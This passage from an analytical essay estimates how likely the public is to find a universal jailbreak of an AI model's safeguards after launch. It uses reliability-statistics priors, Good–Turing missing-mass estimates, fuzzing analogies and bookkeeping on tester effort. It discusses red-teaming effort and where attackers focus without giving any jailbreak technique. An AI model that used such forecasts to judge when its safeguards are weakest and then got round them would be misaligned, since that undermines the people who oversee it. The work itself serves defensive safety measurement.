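The constant hazard is an assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could show that software in aircraft and other critical systems is reliable enough. They consider a constant hazard plausible because only the first failure matters, so it makes no difference if one fault hides another. The slow start of Anthropic's public challenge suggests that the assumption suits jailbreaks less well.

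### Weighing the possible hazards

To get a single forecast, the developer has to say how likely each hazard seemed before the test. Statisticians call this a prior. The forecast for Anthropic's public challenge used a flat prior, which treats every value of h as equally likely. After H clean hours, the weight on each value is H·e^(−hH), so high hazards have lost most of their weight. The chance of no find in the next E hours is the average of e^(−hE) over those weights:

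∫ H·e^(−hH)·e^(−hE) dh = H/(H + E)

With H at 3,000 and E at 30,000, the chance of no universal jailbreak in the first month is 3,000/33,000, or 9 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 91 per cent.

The flat prior heavily favours high hazards, though it sounds neutral. It makes a hazard between one per 100 and one per 1,000 hours ten times as likely as one between one per 1,000 and one per 10,000 hours, because the first range is ten times as wide. The Jeffreys prior gives each hazard a weight proportional to 1/√h, so each tenfold band has only about three times the weight of the band below it. Statisticians like this prior because it gives the same forecast whether they describe the model by its hazard or by its average waiting time. The chance of no find becomes the square root of H/(H + E), which is 30 per cent here, so the chance of at least one is 70 per cent.

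Both results are special cases of a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give for the chance of no failure:

[(b + H)/(b + H + E)]^a

The constants a and b describe the prior. The flat prior has a = 1 and b = 0, and the Jeffreys prior has a = ½ and b = 0. Letting a shrink to zero gives every tenfold band the same weight, which might seem fairer. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if a test then finds nothing, the formula gives a 100 per cent chance of no failure, however long the future search.

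With the flat prior, the chance of a find is one half when E equals H. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again. For the invented model, the chance of a find reaches one half after another 3,000 hours, on the third day after launch. Under the Jeffreys prior, it reaches one half after 9,000 hours, on the ninth day.

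The result also shows how much testing it takes to support a strong claim. Regulators often want fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from aircraft systems. Without other evidence, testers would need a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to reach even odds that a system will last another billion. The invented developer has a more modest aim, a 90 per cent chance of a clean first month, but would still need 270,000 clean hours under the flat prior and about 128,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

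A developer with good reasons to trust its safeguards can put them into the formula, but those reasons will then largely determine the estimate. To get even odds of a clean month after only 3,000 hours of testing, with a at 1, the developer needs b to be 27,000. That prior already gives a 47 per cent chance of a clean month before any testing, so the test adds only three percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini similarly found that someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million hours must have nearly believed it at the start.

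### Skill, changed safeguards and silence

The calculation so far treats an hour of public effort the same as an hour of testing. A better forecast replaces H and E with effective hours, H′ and E′, measured in hours of an average tester's work on the system as launched.

| Adjustment | H′ | E′ | Chance of a find, flat prior | Chance of a find, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 30,000 | 91% | 70% |
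| A public hour is worth a tenth of a tester's | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 29% |
| Attackers are twice as productive as testers | 3,000 | 60,000 | 95% | 78% |
| Only the last 1,000 test hours covered the final safeguards | 1,000 | 30,000 | 97% | 82% |
| Testers reported only 80% of what they found | 2,400 | 30,000 | 93% | 73% |
| The last three adjustments together | 800 | 60,000 | 99% | 89% |

Skill matters most in this table, and it can raise or lower the estimate. Most people who try to jailbreak a new model are probably less skilled than paid testers, but a few may be better, and AI tools keep improving. A developer could estimate the skill ratio by having testers and ordinary bounty participants attack an older model with known jailbreaks, then comparing how many each group finds per hour.

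Automated testing makes the comparison harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. Whether the test equipment and the judge of the results can be trusted then matters more than the length of the test. Likewise, a million automated attempts should count for little unless the same attacking program has found universal jailbreaks elsewhere.

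If the developer has changed the safeguards and is sure that each change only made them stronger, all 3,000 hours still count. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without failure can show that it hasn't, so the cautious choice is to count only the hours since the last change. If the developer halves the hazard halfway through the month after launch, E′ falls to 22,500, but the chance of a find under the flat prior falls only to 88 per cent.

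If testers keep some finds to themselves before launch, a clean record is weaker evidence, so H′ falls. If people stay silent after launch, perhaps to save a jailbreak for a later model, the developer is less likely to hear about a jailbreak, but the chance that somebody has one doesn't change. With half of the finders silent, the chance of a report is 83 per cent under the flat prior and 59 per cent under the Jeffreys prior. Anyone checking the forecast against public reports should use these lower figures.

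Under the flat prior, the odds of at least one find are E′ to H′, so doubling the estimate of public effort has the same effect as halving the amount of testing. A rough figure for E′ is therefore more useful than a precise count of test hours.

### Kinds of jailbreak that nobody has reported

The testers' 3,000 hours also produced 200 reports of narrower jailbreaks that worked. Suppose the developer sorts them into 30 kinds, 12 of which appear in only one report. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next success is of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of reports, which here is 12/200, or 6 per cent.

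This works because, when each report is removed in turn, exactly 12 of the 200 are of a kind that does not appear among the other 199. In those 12 cases, a developer who had seen only the rest would not have seen that kind before.

The testers had one success about every 15 hours, so a new kind of jailbreak should turn up about every 250 hours. If people spend 1,000 hours a day on attempts, they should find roughly four new kinds a day just after launch. The rate then falls as fewer kinds remain to be found. The estimate doesn't measure severity, and the developer cannot apply it to universal jailbreaks alone, because there are no reports of them and the fraction is therefore 0/0.

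The 6 per cent is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that uses the same estimate for a different purpose, cites a guarantee for any mixture of kinds. With probability 1 − γ, the error after N reports is at most

1/N + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/N)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies a margin of about 36 points either way for 200 reports at 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst case, and the usual error for counts like these would be much smaller, perhaps five points.

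Forecasting how many new kinds will appear over a month is harder still. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, compares methods that biologists use to predict how many new species a second expedition will find. For a second expedition no longer than the first, the standard choice is the Good–Toulmin formula:

φ₁r − φ₂r² + φ₃r³ − …

Here φ₁ is the number of kinds seen once, φ₂ the number seen twice and so on, and r is the new effort divided by the old. When r is much larger than 1, the later terms outweigh the earlier ones and the formula becomes useless. For large r, Eriksson assumes that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law, and predicts S·[(1 + r)^α − 1] new kinds, where S is the number of kinds already seen and α is φ₁/S.

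Suppose 12 of the 30 kinds appeared once, 7 twice, 4 three times, 2 four times, and the other 5 more often. A formula by the biostatistician Anne Chao estimates the total number of kinds still undiscovered as φ₁²/(2φ₂), where φ₁ is the number of kinds seen once and φ₂ the number seen twice. Here that is about 10.

| Method | New kinds in the next 3,000 hours | New kinds in the next 30,000 hours |
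|---|---|---|
| Good–Toulmin | 6 | Unusable |
| Chao's total | 7 | 10 |
| Power law | 10 | 48 |

The methods give fairly similar estimates for the first three days after launch. By the end of the month, their estimates differ by a factor of almost five, and the 200 reports don't show which is right. Chao's figure is a lower bound, so the developer should prepare for more than ten.

### From fuzzers to users

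Software testers have used the same estimate. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each path an input takes through the code as a species. He ran a popular fuzzer on an image-processing library and counted the paths that only one input had taken.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
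| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The fuzzer caused no crashes. Since any crash would have counted as a new species, Böhme uses the chance of finding a new path as an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program. The time since the last new path was a much worse measure of progress, because it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

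He tested the approach on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew. Forecasts were less reliable when the fuzzer learned from its own results. After ten minutes on the image library, it had covered 70.5 per cent of the code, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 per cent. The actual figure was 83.3 per cent, because the fuzzer had found a productive direction and followed it, as people looking for jailbreaks also do.

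A fuzzer's inputs show little about what ordinary users will do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply the same fraction to reports from beta testers. If each report comes from a randomly chosen user, the share of reports describing a defect that nobody else reported estimates the chance that the next user meets an unseen one. They argue that the estimate holds even when one defect blocks the way to others, because only users who reach the blocking defect could ever meet those behind it.

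The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3 per cent and the mean true value 27.7 per cent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of the samples, so a developer relying on one such sample would be too optimistic almost half the time. The paper tests the method only on simulated data.

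A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing when it looks low adds another error, because it will sometimes stop on a lucky day. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid this by imagining a gambler who bets that the missing mass is below some threshold u. After each test session, the gambler's money grows or shrinks by the factor

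1 + λ(u − x)

where x is 1 if the session shows a new kind of failure and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet. If the missing mass is really above u, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake. With u at 5 per cent and λ at 0.5, 122 sessions in a row with nothing new are enough to reach it. One new kind along the way sets the gambler back by about 26 sessions.

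The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times. It gave tighter limits than two methods based directly on Good–Turing when tested on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. It still needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 per cent.

### When attackers search differently

All these estimates assume that the same sort of search continues. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) limits the claim to an attacker "with similar or less resources" and a fuzzer no more efficient than the tester's. Its example is a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, however small the estimated risk becomes.

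Suppose 190 of the 200 reports came from one family of techniques that the testers knew well, and 4 of those were the only report of their kind. The other 10 came from a family the testers hardly tried, and 8 of those were the only report of their kind. The missing mass is about 2 per cent in the familiar family and 80 per cent in the neglected one. If half of the public's successes come from each family, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is 41 per cent. The overall figure of 6 per cent is correct only for people who divide their effort as the testers did.

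Li and colleagues can correct for such differences by giving more weight to new failures on tasks that testers sampled too rarely. In the example, the neglected family's share is 5 per cent in testing and 50 per cent after launch, so each report from it would count ten times, which also gives 41 per cent. But their method requires this ratio to be known and limited. A developer can meet that condition when it chooses the test tasks and knows how customers use its product. Nobody knows the ratio for attackers in advance, and no weight can help with a family that testers never tried.

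Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's argument about hidden defects fails for a similar reason. Ordinary users who meet a fault mostly carry on with their work, while attackers who find a weakness tell others and concentrate on it. An attack route that one tester in 200 tried could become the most popular within a day, leaving the share of reports measured in testing far out of date.

Jailbreak reports also tend to be poor samples for Good–Turing, which relies on duplicates. A curated list with one entry per jailbreak has no duplicates, so the estimated missing mass is 100 per cent. Bounties that pay only the first finder discourage duplicate reports, which also raises the estimate.

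The estimate also depends on how a developer defines a kind of jailbreak. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses Good–Turing methods to measure how much of a system's working conditions its data cover too thinly. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, that share rose as the number of categories for the same data increased from 14 to 44 to 78. Almost every jailbreak would be new if a developer counted each combination of FAR.AI's building blocks as a kind, but the share of new ones might be close to zero if it grouped together all the jailbreaks that one fix blocks.

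### Learning from earlier launches

Data from earlier launches can replace the flat and Jeffreys priors. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, *a* acts like a number of past finds and *b* like a number of past hours. Suppose the developer has launched five similar models. In four of them, people found the first universal jailbreak after 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 15,000 hours. In the fifth, they found none in 20,000 hours. That makes four finds in 50,000 hours.

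If the new model had the same hazard as those five, a would be 4 and b would be 50,000. After 3,000 clean hours of testing, the chance of a find in the first month would be

1 − (53,000/83,000)⁴ = 83 per cent

The models probably differ, so the old evidence should count for less. If the developer gives it a quarter of its weight, a is 1 and b is 12,500, and the chance falls to 66 per cent. The average hazard is still one find per 12,500 hours, but the forecast now gives more probability to the new model being unusually strong. A full analysis would estimate the discount from how much the earlier launches varied, though five launches would give only a rough value.

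Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of pooling data from different products. They point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so a new one may not belong with the old ones. Even a perfect record is only weak evidence of future success. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier uses, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five clean launches, that is 6/7, which leaves a 14 per cent chance of failure.

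The developer should choose between priors, discounts and adjustments by testing them on launches that were not used to set them. It should commit to a forecast before each launch, using only earlier records, and score it afterwards. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if somebody finds a universal jailbreak and 0 if nobody does. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 91 per cent scores 0.008 if there is a find and 0.83 if there is none. The developer should hold back whole launches rather than a random selection of reports, because reports from one launch often share a weakness, and splitting them between fitting and testing would make the test too easy.

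If the true chance of a jailbreak in the first month were 91 per cent at every launch, a forecaster who saw only whether one appeared would need about 23 launches to reach odds of 20 to 1 favouring that figure over a rival forecast of 70 per cent. Recording the hours of effort before each find would help, because it would distinguish a find after 500 hours from one after 29,000.

### The records a forecast needs

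Most of the necessary information already passes through developers' hands, but they would have to record it in a form that allows comparisons.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Hours of searching for each version of the safeguards, including searches that found nothing | Gives H and shows how much of it still applies |
| Estimated hours of attack after launch, from usage logs | Gives E |
| Everyone's total hours at the time of each find | Places each find on a curve against effort |
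| All successful reports and near misses, including duplicates | Supports Good–Turing and provides enough events to estimate a rate |
| Results of testers and outsiders on the same older model | Compares their skill |
| Date of every change to the safeguards | Shows when a new curve may begin |
| Separate dates for discovery, report, fix and publication | Corrects for delayed or missing reports |
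| Severity at the time of the report, and a written rule for what counts as the same kind | Keeps the counts comparable between launches |

Developers could publish the totals without describing any jailbreaks. They would also have to include unsuccessful campaigns, since publishing only the successful ones would make new models look safer than they are. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini described the lack of records on how well software methods had worked as an important missed opportunity. They wanted the industry to find ways to counter the commercial incentives for secrecy.
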